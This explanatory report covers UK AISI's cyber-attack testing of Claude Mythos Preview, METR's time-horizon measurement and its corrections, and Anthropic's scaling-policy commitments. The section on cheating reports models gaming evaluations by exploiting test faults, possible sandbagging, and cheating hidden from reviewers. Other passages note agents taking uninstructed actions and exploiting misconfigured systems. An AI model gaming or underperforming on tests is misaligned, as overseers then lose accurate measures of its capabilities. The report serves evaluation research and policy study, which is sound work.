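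Most cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each tests only one or a few skills, whereas a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Testers give the model access to the network, tell it to attack, and count the steps it completes. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

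Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software first. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed an entire simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It could not complete "Cooling Tower", a second simulation based on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers.

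AISI then tested a later version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had released to its partners. The model finished the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported in May.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 60%. If the two versions were equally able, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as 3 against 6 in about 37% of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result points the same way, but its sample is also small.

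For a defender, it matters more that some attempts succeeded than that most failed. If each attempt has a 30% chance and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries three times has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the first failed attempt might alert someone, but AISI's network had no defenders and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and could not say how it would do against a well-defended one. The result is also a lower bound, because the model was still improving as testers raised the budget to the 100 million limit.

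### What the government learned from the attack test

Anthropic had already told the public that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Sceptics suspected exaggeration, and the company had an obvious interest in impressing people. AISI's test gave ministers an outside check on the claim.

AISI also made a comparison that a company normally cannot. It ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ten times each on the same network with the same budget. Anthropic could test rivals' public models this way, but it does not usually have access to their unreleased ones.

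Testing both versions also cleared up a public confusion. Some people had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), they were relying on results from the early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5, and the comparison changed once AISI and others had tested the released version. This is a concern for testing before release, because testers may see a weaker model than customers get.

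AISI's results over several years also showed how quickly its predictions were going out of date. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too, though AISI could not tell whether this was a lasting change or a single jump. A government would find it hard to build such a record from individual company reports, because companies use different tests and change them.

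A well-read official could still have learned much of this without AISI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded in June that the released version was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploiting known weaknesses. Epoch also examined how good the model is at finding new weaknesses in real software, which AISI's network attack did not isolate. The evidence on this was more mixed. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, got one minor weakness and four false alarms from the model.

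But Epoch published two months after AISI, and part of its evidence came from AISI's tests. Without the institute, the public evidence would have come later, and there would have been less of it. In 2024 AISI argued that state testers also have the advantage of being able to use national security knowledge in their tests. That may be true of its unpublished work, but nothing in its public account of the network attack depends on secret information.

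After the test, AISI recommended installing updates, controlling access to systems, configuring them securely and keeping logs. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, already ran a scheme teaching the basics. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* notes that AISI and the NCSC had published joint advice on 30 March about using AI for defence, before Anthropic announced the model. The finding made this advice more urgent but did not change its content much.

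### Access depends on companies and on Washington

All of this work required models that the British government does not own, which AISI gets through voluntary agreements. By the end of 2025 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Cohere, and it added Microsoft in May 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could change this.

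AISI's access to American models became less certain in 2026. In June the United States temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI, the first time the company had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had the model. He also said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported.

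On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an unnamed official said the companies were American and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. If so, AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra would have had to wait for American testers to finish.

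*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed press reports on 11 October that the White House had reversed its ban. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between two newspaper reports, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. Narayan told reporters that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

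Seventeen days is a short time, but companies release models quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all came out on 22 September. AISI could test those after release, as any customer could, and would lose only the advance warning. But Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners. If companies keep restricting their most dangerous models this way, a government without a special arrangement will be unable to test the models it most needs to know about.

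If American companies stopped cooperating entirely, AISI could still test models that anyone can download. In July 2026 it found that the best of these performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading private models released four to seven months earlier. The British government could therefore measure roughly where the frontier had been about half a year before. That would help it plan, but ministers would not get advance warning about next month's release.

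### The American counterpart

The United States has its own testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute and then CAISI. It got its current name in 2026, when an executive order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

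CAISI and AISI have often worked together. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI worked with both to find weaknesses in the companies' safeguards, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, and found that it trailed leading private American models on cyber tasks.

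On 16 October 2026, CAISSI also published ten voluntary practices with two security agencies, for cases in which AI agents take significant actions during training or testing that nobody instructed. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices draw partly on CAISSI's own secure tests of models and safeguards. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies advise developers, among other things, to expect that agents will often find and exploit badly configured systems.

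Mint's column put the American agency's budget at $10 million a year, a small fraction of AISI's. Yet AISI had to wait for access in September, despite its larger budget and good reputation, because the developers are American companies and the White House could make requests of them. Access has not settled whether the US government has enough capacity, either. Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* named the government's ability to understand and respond to automated AI research as one of seven areas that needed work.

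### Influence on decisions

AISI's influence is harder to document than the rest of its capacity. A UK government factsheet says that AISI's findings feed into daily work with AI companies, national security bodies and other governments, and that officials will use the Trends Report to inform policy. Beaumont wrote that AISI had run exercises with national security teams to prepare for new AI abilities. Leung was both the prime minister's AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer, which at least gave the institute a direct route to the top of government. None of these accounts links a specific decision by ministers to a test result. The clearest documented effect is on companies, which received reports of weaknesses in their safeguards and could fix them.

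AISI's post *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, sets out the technical practices AISI thinks developers most urgently need. On 22 September, the prime minister had committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for the secure and transparent development of the most capable systems. The post draws on three years of testing and research with partners including CAISSI. AISI argues that recent progress has outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, partly because dangers now appear while a company is still developing a model. This also limits AISI's main activity, because tests just before release come too late for dangers that arise during development.

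AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" but hopes that shared best practice could later inform formal technical standards. Its influence comes from its expertise and depends on developers choosing to listen.

### Whether testing built the capacity

A sceptic could argue that the UK government gained most of its AI expertise by paying for experienced staff, and that dangerous capability evaluations added little. AISI hired senior people from DeepMind and Oxford in its first months, before it had done much testing they could learn from. The government could have paid the same people to study AI without running any of these evaluations.

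This explains the size of AISI's staff better than it explains the findings. Hiring alone could not have produced a record of more than 30 systems tested over two years, or the discovery that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated network. Those required running tests. Testing also seems to help with hiring. AISI's recruitment page advertises priority access to top models alongside its funding and computing power, which suggests that access helps persuade specialists to accept a lower salary. Beaumont claims that developers keep cooperating because the evaluations are rigorous. He has an interest in saying so, but a body that only gave policy advice would have less reason to ask for an unreleased model.

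There is no obvious example of a government that spent as much on AI specialists without including testing, so nobody can measure the effect of testing directly. Most plausibly, money paid for the people, while testing produced the findings and gave AISI a reason to build its tools. Both were necessary. Access also required the consent of foreign companies and, as events in September showed, of a foreign government.

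Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose uses for AISI's skills that depend less on early access. AISI could help set requirements for British firms that check AI systems, and the national accreditation body could then certify those firms. Helping to set these requirements would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit. AISI could also work with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, on ways to verify claims about AI systems and to trace what AI agents have done. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn that AISI would overstretch its technical staff, its most critical asset, if it also became a research funder or led the government's own use of AI.

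## METR's time horizon and whether the science improves with use

Defenders of dangerous capability evaluations claim that the tests improve with use because the people who run them find and fix their faults. METR's time horizon is a good case for checking this, since METR has published its method, results and corrections since March 2025. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI uses the same kind of measure to estimate how fast cyber abilities are growing.

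The tasks are mostly ordinary software work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measured this general skill because they thought a sufficiently capable system could develop weapons or copy itself without human help. Many developers had also committed to basing their precautions on measures of capability.

### How METR computes a time horizon

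Kwa and colleagues at METR put together 170 tasks that a program could score. The shortest, such as picking out which of four file names belonged to a shell script (a file of commands), took seconds. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Professionals with about five years' experience on average then did timed work on most of the tasks, for 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

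Next, a model attempts every task about eight times, using software that lets it run commands. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve that turns the length of a task, t, into a probability of success. In a March 2026 technical note, METR (2026) gave the formula as:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model passes half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

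Suppose, for example, that a model passes two thirds of its attempts at half-hour tasks and one fifth of its attempts at four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 2 to 1 at half an hour and 1 to 4 at four hours. The odds fall by a factor of eight over three doublings of task length, so they halve with each doubling, which corresponds to β = 1. The odds are even at one hour, so the 50% horizon is 60 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which the model reaches at 15 minutes. The formula gives the same answer, 60 × 1/4 = 15.

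Real results never fall exactly on such a curve, so METR's software searches for the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to tasks that resemble many others in the suite. To see how much luck might affect the estimate, METR repeats the calculation on thousands of random resamplings of the tasks and attempts, and reports the range that contains 95% of the resulting estimates.

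Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at nearly the same rate. They trusted the growth rate more than any single model's figure, because a suite that happened to contain easy tasks would raise every model's horizon together.

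People often misread time horizons. In a January 2026 note (METR 2026), one of the method's main authors complained that many readers overstate their precision. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours. The human times are also those of people new to the project. When METR tried the method on its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. Nor does a 50% success rate mean that a model has an even chance on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always passed about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

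### Corrections to the first version

METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, with 228 tasks. It added 73 new tasks. It also removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring programs had errors, or a model could easily pass without doing the work. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from its own testing software to Inspect, AISI's toolkit, and checked that the move made little difference to the horizons.

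The new suite changed some figures a lot. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Adding long tasks made the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 much narrower, as intended. But older models' figures fell and newer ones' rose, so this routine improvement to the test shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about 20%, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

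One part of the method, the timing of long tasks, got worse. People had timed 6 of the 14 in the original suite but only 5 of the 31 in the new one, and METR estimated times for the rest.

About a month later, on 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its own statistics. Its fitting software included a penalty on steep curves, a common way to keep estimates from becoming extreme. The penalty flattened every model's curve, which made the curves of strong models cross the 50% line at longer task lengths. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

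The METR researcher who described the mistake then looked for others in the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model on the chart at the time, with a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. When he counted all its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as passes, its horizon fell to nine hours, even though its record had improved. A few failures on trivial tasks had made the curve shallow, and the suite had too few very long tasks to pull down its far end. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

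Errors in the human times are harder to fix. The researcher calculated that 80% of the estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the truth, which is a wide margin. METR probably overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks the most, and allowing for this might reduce Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25–40%. Most of these alternative estimates fall within METR's published intervals, which are very wide.

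Because METR had released its data, outsiders could also look for faults. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and dropped the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A model that goes from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both gains are tenfold. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's did. They did not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

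### Running out of tasks

These corrections made the estimates more accurate, but they could not help once models passed nearly every task. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) called the enlarged suite nearly saturated, weeks after its release. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the model failed too few tasks to show where its ability ended.

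The obvious remedy is longer tasks, but timing people on them takes many hours. METR usually needs about four attempts per task, so thirty tasks of 160 hours each (about a month's work per task) would take 19,200 hours, more than seven times the human effort behind the whole original suite. If horizons double every four months or so, the time a person needs to complete a task at the frontier doubles just as often. METR can estimate task lengths instead, but those estimates are the weakest part of its data.

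### When models cheat

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a different problem. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic software.

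| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At the growth rates METR had measured for recent years, that gap equals 13 to 20 months of progress.

None of the three rules is satisfactory. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, since finding a loophole takes some skill but not the skill the task was meant to measure. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

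METR did not regard any of the figures as robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below the most serious threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The conclusion may well be right, but one of the main reasons to test a model is to find out whether it departs from the trend, and the trend itself cannot show that.

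Other testers have had the same difficulty. In July 2026, AISI reported that all five models it had checked cheated, in between 7.8% and 14.1% of attempts at its cyber tasks. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article by Smith, reports an earlier example in which METR measured a time horizon of 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4 under the usual rule and 13 hours if cheating counted. If that is right, the scoring rule changed the result by a factor of about two for GPT-5.4, compared with more than 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

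METR looks for cheating with keyword searches and language models, and several people then review the suspicious attempts. This adds time to a process that usually takes at least one or two weeks per model, and it can still miss some cheating. A model that hides its cheating better could cheat just as often and appear more honest. METR also suspects that the wording of its instructions affects how often models cheat, so the test itself may cause some of the cheating. Cheating inflates scores, but scores can also be too low if a model sandbags, meaning it performs below its real ability.

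### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026 METR published a new set of tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Some of them are open-ended. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Some abilities have continued to grow exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding.

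The new tasks address a weakness that Kwa and colleagues admitted at the start. Unlike most work, the original tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models did worse on the messier ones. Human judges can assess work that no program can score, and they are probably harder to fool with an exploit. But they are slower, and other judges might reach different verdicts. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the change, but he also said that much more work was needed.

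Figures from inside companies show how large the gap with ordinary work may be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to argue that forecasters who extend METR's trend greatly overestimate the length of the real research tasks AI can do, and that the gap is growing. He blames the use of tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and credits METR with trying to fix this.

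Under METR's formula, the agents' 50% horizon was roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, if every task in OpenAI's two groups had the group's middle length (2.8 and 5.7 hours). That is a doubling about every five months, close to METR's trend but at a much lower level than the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Mythos Preview. The 80% horizon would barely have moved, from about 13 minutes to 16, which fits Naam's point that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly. But two data points per month make a very loose fit, and these short lengths are far outside the range OpenAI reported. The kinds of tasks researchers give agents may also have changed over the year.

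### The case for starting with imperfect tests

Holden Karnofsky has argued that developers should start using imperfect risk practices early and then improve them, instead of waiting until they are sound. Dangerous models might arrive before the science matures, and some faults appear only when people use a test on a model that matters. We can use the history of METR's time horizon to check how well this works.

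| Fault | What has happened to it |
|---|---|
| Confusing tasks and scoring errors | METR removed or repaired many in January 2026 |
| Penalty that flattened the curves | METR corrected it in March 2026 |
| Difficulty that does not rise evenly with task length | Nguyen and Fithian published better-fitting estimates in October 2026 |
| Too few long tasks | METR doubled their number, models reached the new ceiling within months, and METR added longer tasks in November |
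| Human times missing for long tasks | Worse in Time Horizon 1.1 than in the original |
| Tasks tidier than real work | Kwa and colleagues named the problem in 2025, and METR added open-ended tasks in November 2026 |
| Cheating that changes the result | A minor problem in early versions and a serious one by June 2026, with no agreed solution |

METR and outside statisticians quickly fixed the faults in arithmetic and task design, most of which they found only because METR had released a working version. This is good evidence for Karnofsky's argument. The early version was also informative despite its faults. Several corrections have changed the estimated speed of progress, but the finding of exponential growth on software tasks has held after all of them.

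Critics object that models outgrow tests faster than testers can improve them, and the dates support this objection. METR released Time Horizon 1.1 on 29 January and declared its upper range unreliable on 8 May, 14 weeks later. In the 28 weeks between then and the November tests, METR had no time-horizon measurement that it trusted for the strongest models, while companies kept releasing new ones. Cheating also became a serious problem because models had improved, so testers can't expect to solve it permanently.

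This objection weakens the claim that tests improve with use, because a test can become more accurate for last year's models while becoming less informative about the newest ones. Anyone who relies on a test needs to know how close models are to its ceiling, as well as how wide the interval is. The objection does not favour waiting, though, since a group that started work in 2026 would have faced the same models with less experience.

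Some people also argue that such measurements speed up AI development. A rising curve can attract investment, and developers can train models on the tasks in a respected test. Nguyen and Fithian presume that the time-horizon chart has convinced many people that AI will bring future investment returns. They also credit it with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown, and name the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders among those who took up the campaign. They do not estimate how much money or political pressure the chart produced, so its net effect is unknown. METR limits training on its tasks by keeping about 85% of them private.

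A narrower version of the charge has better support. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it wanted to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A rival can learn little about how to build a better model from a published time horizon, but might learn more from detailed evidence from inside a company. Withholding that evidence protects against this risk, but it also prevents outsiders from checking METR's conclusions as Nguyen and Fithian could check its chart.

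## Anthropic's scaling policy and commitments that depend on tests

A measurement such as METR's time horizon changes what a developer does only if someone has decided in advance how to respond to each result. An if-then commitment is such a decision, and defenders of dangerous capability evaluations claim that the tests make these commitments workable. Anthropic's record is the best one for checking this claim. The company published the first safety framework in September 2023, applied the framework's stronger protections to a model in May 2025, and dropped its promise to pause in February 2026.

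### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea and now works at Anthropic, set out a worked example for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in September 2024. The danger in his example is a model that could take the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that many more people could make them. The commitment has four parts:

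- a capability that triggers it, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire: the model can advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon;
- tests that show whether a model is near the tripwire;
- two protections: a form of release in which even a determined user reliably fails to get the advice, and storage from which a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to steal the weights;
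- a delay if either protection is missing, during which the developer does not release the model or even keep a copy of it.

Developers need both safeguards against misuse and security for the model's weights, because users can often jailbreak a model and anyone who has the weights can train its refusals away. In 2024 nobody had a reliable way to prevent jailbreaks, so developers had to start working on one long before they needed it. If a model lacks the dangerous capability, its developer doesn't need these protections and pays only for the tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published frameworks with similar elements by then.

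In the most direct test, evaluators would give capable people without expertise some basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a real weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky described more practical but less faithful substitutes. Participants could do laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials, much as in the Active Site trial. A human expert could play the part of the model over a chat service to show where advice helps most, and evaluators could turn those conversations into questions for a real model. The simplest substitute is a set of questions about biology and chemistry, which most evaluators were using at the time. Answering them is much easier than guiding an amateur to a weapon, so a model that does badly is probably far from the tripwire.

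A developer needs to act before a model reaches the tripwire, because users may get more out of a model than the testers did. Karnofsky suggested a buffer, so that the protections become due when tests suggest the capability is near. Anthropic's first policy quantified the buffer. The company would test again whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and it wanted a warning at least a sixfold increase before the threshold. A model that narrowly avoided triggering the warning would still be a 1.5-fold increase (6/4) short of the threshold at the next test. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead.

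Easy tests also lose their value once models pass them, as happened with the written biology tests. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed pairing each tripwire with limit evals, the hardest tests of the capability that someone could in principle run and use for decisions within a year or so. The limit eval for the weapons tripwire would require a model to guide an amateur through an entire safe task as difficult as making the weapon.

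Limit evals would be a backstop if models improved suddenly. They would also give designers of quicker tests a target, because each skill that a model needs for the hard test can be tested separately. A model that passed the limit eval might still lack the dangerous capability, since a controlled test differs from real-world conditions, but nobody would have a practical way left to find out. Karnofsky thought that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and put the protections in place.

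Tests cannot decide where a tripwire belongs. Karnofsky wanted each one to rest on a plausible account of harm and to concern dangers that need difficult protections, since developers may as well adopt easy ones at once. He looked for a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion, even after society had taken countermeasures. Six capabilities seemed to him to be good candidates:

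- helping a non-expert to make chemical or biological weapons;
- helping a moderately funded state programme to make far more damaging ones;
- making professional persuasion much cheaper for the effect it has;
- greatly strengthening such a state's cyber operations;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of serious software vulnerabilities;
- automating or greatly speeding up AI research itself.

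He conceded that nobody had yet published an in-depth analysis of the threat behind any of them, and that judgements about how much risk to tolerate would always play a large part.

### Why people who disagree can accept the same condition

Suppose, for illustration, that strict protections would cost 100 units and testing costs 2. One official thinks there is a 60% chance that models will cross the tripwire within a few years, and another thinks the chance is 1%. If the law requires protections immediately, both have to accept a cost of 100, and the second is nearly sure that the money is wasted. Under a conditional rule, which requires protections only if models cross the tripwire, the first expects to pay 2 + 60 = 62 and the second 2 + 1 = 3. The second official can accept this rule because he expects to pay for little more than testing, and the first can accept it because she expects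 the protections to arrive soon.

People who disagree about forecasts still have to agree that a model with the capability would justify the protections, and that the test can identify such a model. If they don't trust the test, they will repeat their argument when the results come in.

Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre where METR began, argued in 2023 that very good scaling policies could cut the risk from AI perhaps tenfold. He expected dangerous capabilities to appear before a catastrophe, so a company would either manage the risk or pause when its protections were clearly inadequate. He thought there was a well over 90% chance that Anthropic's first threshold would trigger early enough.

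Christiano thought voluntary policies made good regulation more likely, because they gave officials information about existing practice and made serious precautions look legitimate. He would have had significant reservations about the policies if he had thought they made good regulation less likely. He did not regard them as a substitute for law, since some companies would not adopt them and nobody would oversee them adequately. He also thought that a global, enforced pause that included computing hardware would reduce risk further, although it would have significant downsides and be politically hard to achieve.

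Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's policy, argued to campaigners for a pause that unless they wanted a permanent stop, they must have some condition in mind for ending the pause. They could ask companies to write that condition into their policies. He thought companies and governments would accept strict rules for models that did not yet exist, because they give up possible future gains more readily than present ones. Regulators would then have an easier task, because most developers would already comply.

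Hubinger's story ended with a much harder condition. Once a model might be able to take control from humans, its developer would have to show that it understood the model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception. Nobody knew how to do that in 2023, so he wanted policies to explicitly leave room for such a test. Companies that later could not pass it would have to stop scaling.

Critics attacked the voluntary stage. One defended an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, that had called for a pause on giant training runs. He replied to Hubinger that a company pausing until it believes its models are safe faces the same competitive pressure that made it scale up. He wanted outsiders to decide when scaling could resume. Another critic feared that governments would adopt the companies' own framework and give the public a false sense of safety. Less than three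 years later, Anthropic itself made a similar argument about competitive pressure.

### The policy before its first real use

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 called for security against theft by criminals and terrorists, and strong measures against misuse. If Anthropic could not provide the protections a new model needed, it would pause.

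Christiano particularly valued that Anthropic had named the test results that would trigger ASL-3 and had promised to publish a definition of ASL-4, with tests, before scaling past ASL-3. Neither feature lasted in the form he praised. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, replaced the pre-specified tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. According to GovAI, the company never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards before it abandoned them.

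A flexible argument can be more accurate than a fixed test because evaluators can use the best evidence available at the time. But it is harder for outsiders to check, since they need access and expertise to judge whether a company's case is sound, while anyone can see whether a model has passed a named test.

Anthropic also moved one threshold as models improved. The first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as a trigger for stronger protections. The second made it only a checkpoint for further testing, because Anthropic had decided that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not justify ASL-3. That may have been a fair correction of an early guess, but it also meant that a company could change a condition it had set for itself as its models approached it.

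Anthropic also reported smaller shortcomings: it had completed one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged that the tests were unlikely to have substantially underestimated the model's capabilities.

The table gives the main changes from 2023 to 2026.

| Version | The "if" | The "then" |
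|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Anthropic names test results that trigger ASL-3 | ASL-3 protections, or a pause |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Affirmative case replaces fixed tests; self-replication becomes a checkpoint; AI research becomes a threshold | Anthropic ties protections to specific capabilities instead of whole models |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two separate thresholds for AI research; a new one for helping state weapons programmes | Both call for protections beyond ASL-3 |
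| 2.2 (May 2025) | No change | ASL-3 security no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | One, higher threshold for AI research | ASL-3 stays; the promise to pause goes |

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic prepared for the stronger ASL-3 standard before any model required it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need the standard, but the company expected that one of its next models might. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model was below the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The results of Anthropic's weapons-planning trial were part of the background to that decision.

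Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It said it would continue testing and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. Because it placed the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe, an ambiguous result was enough to trigger the protections, as it would have been under Karnofsky's buffer.

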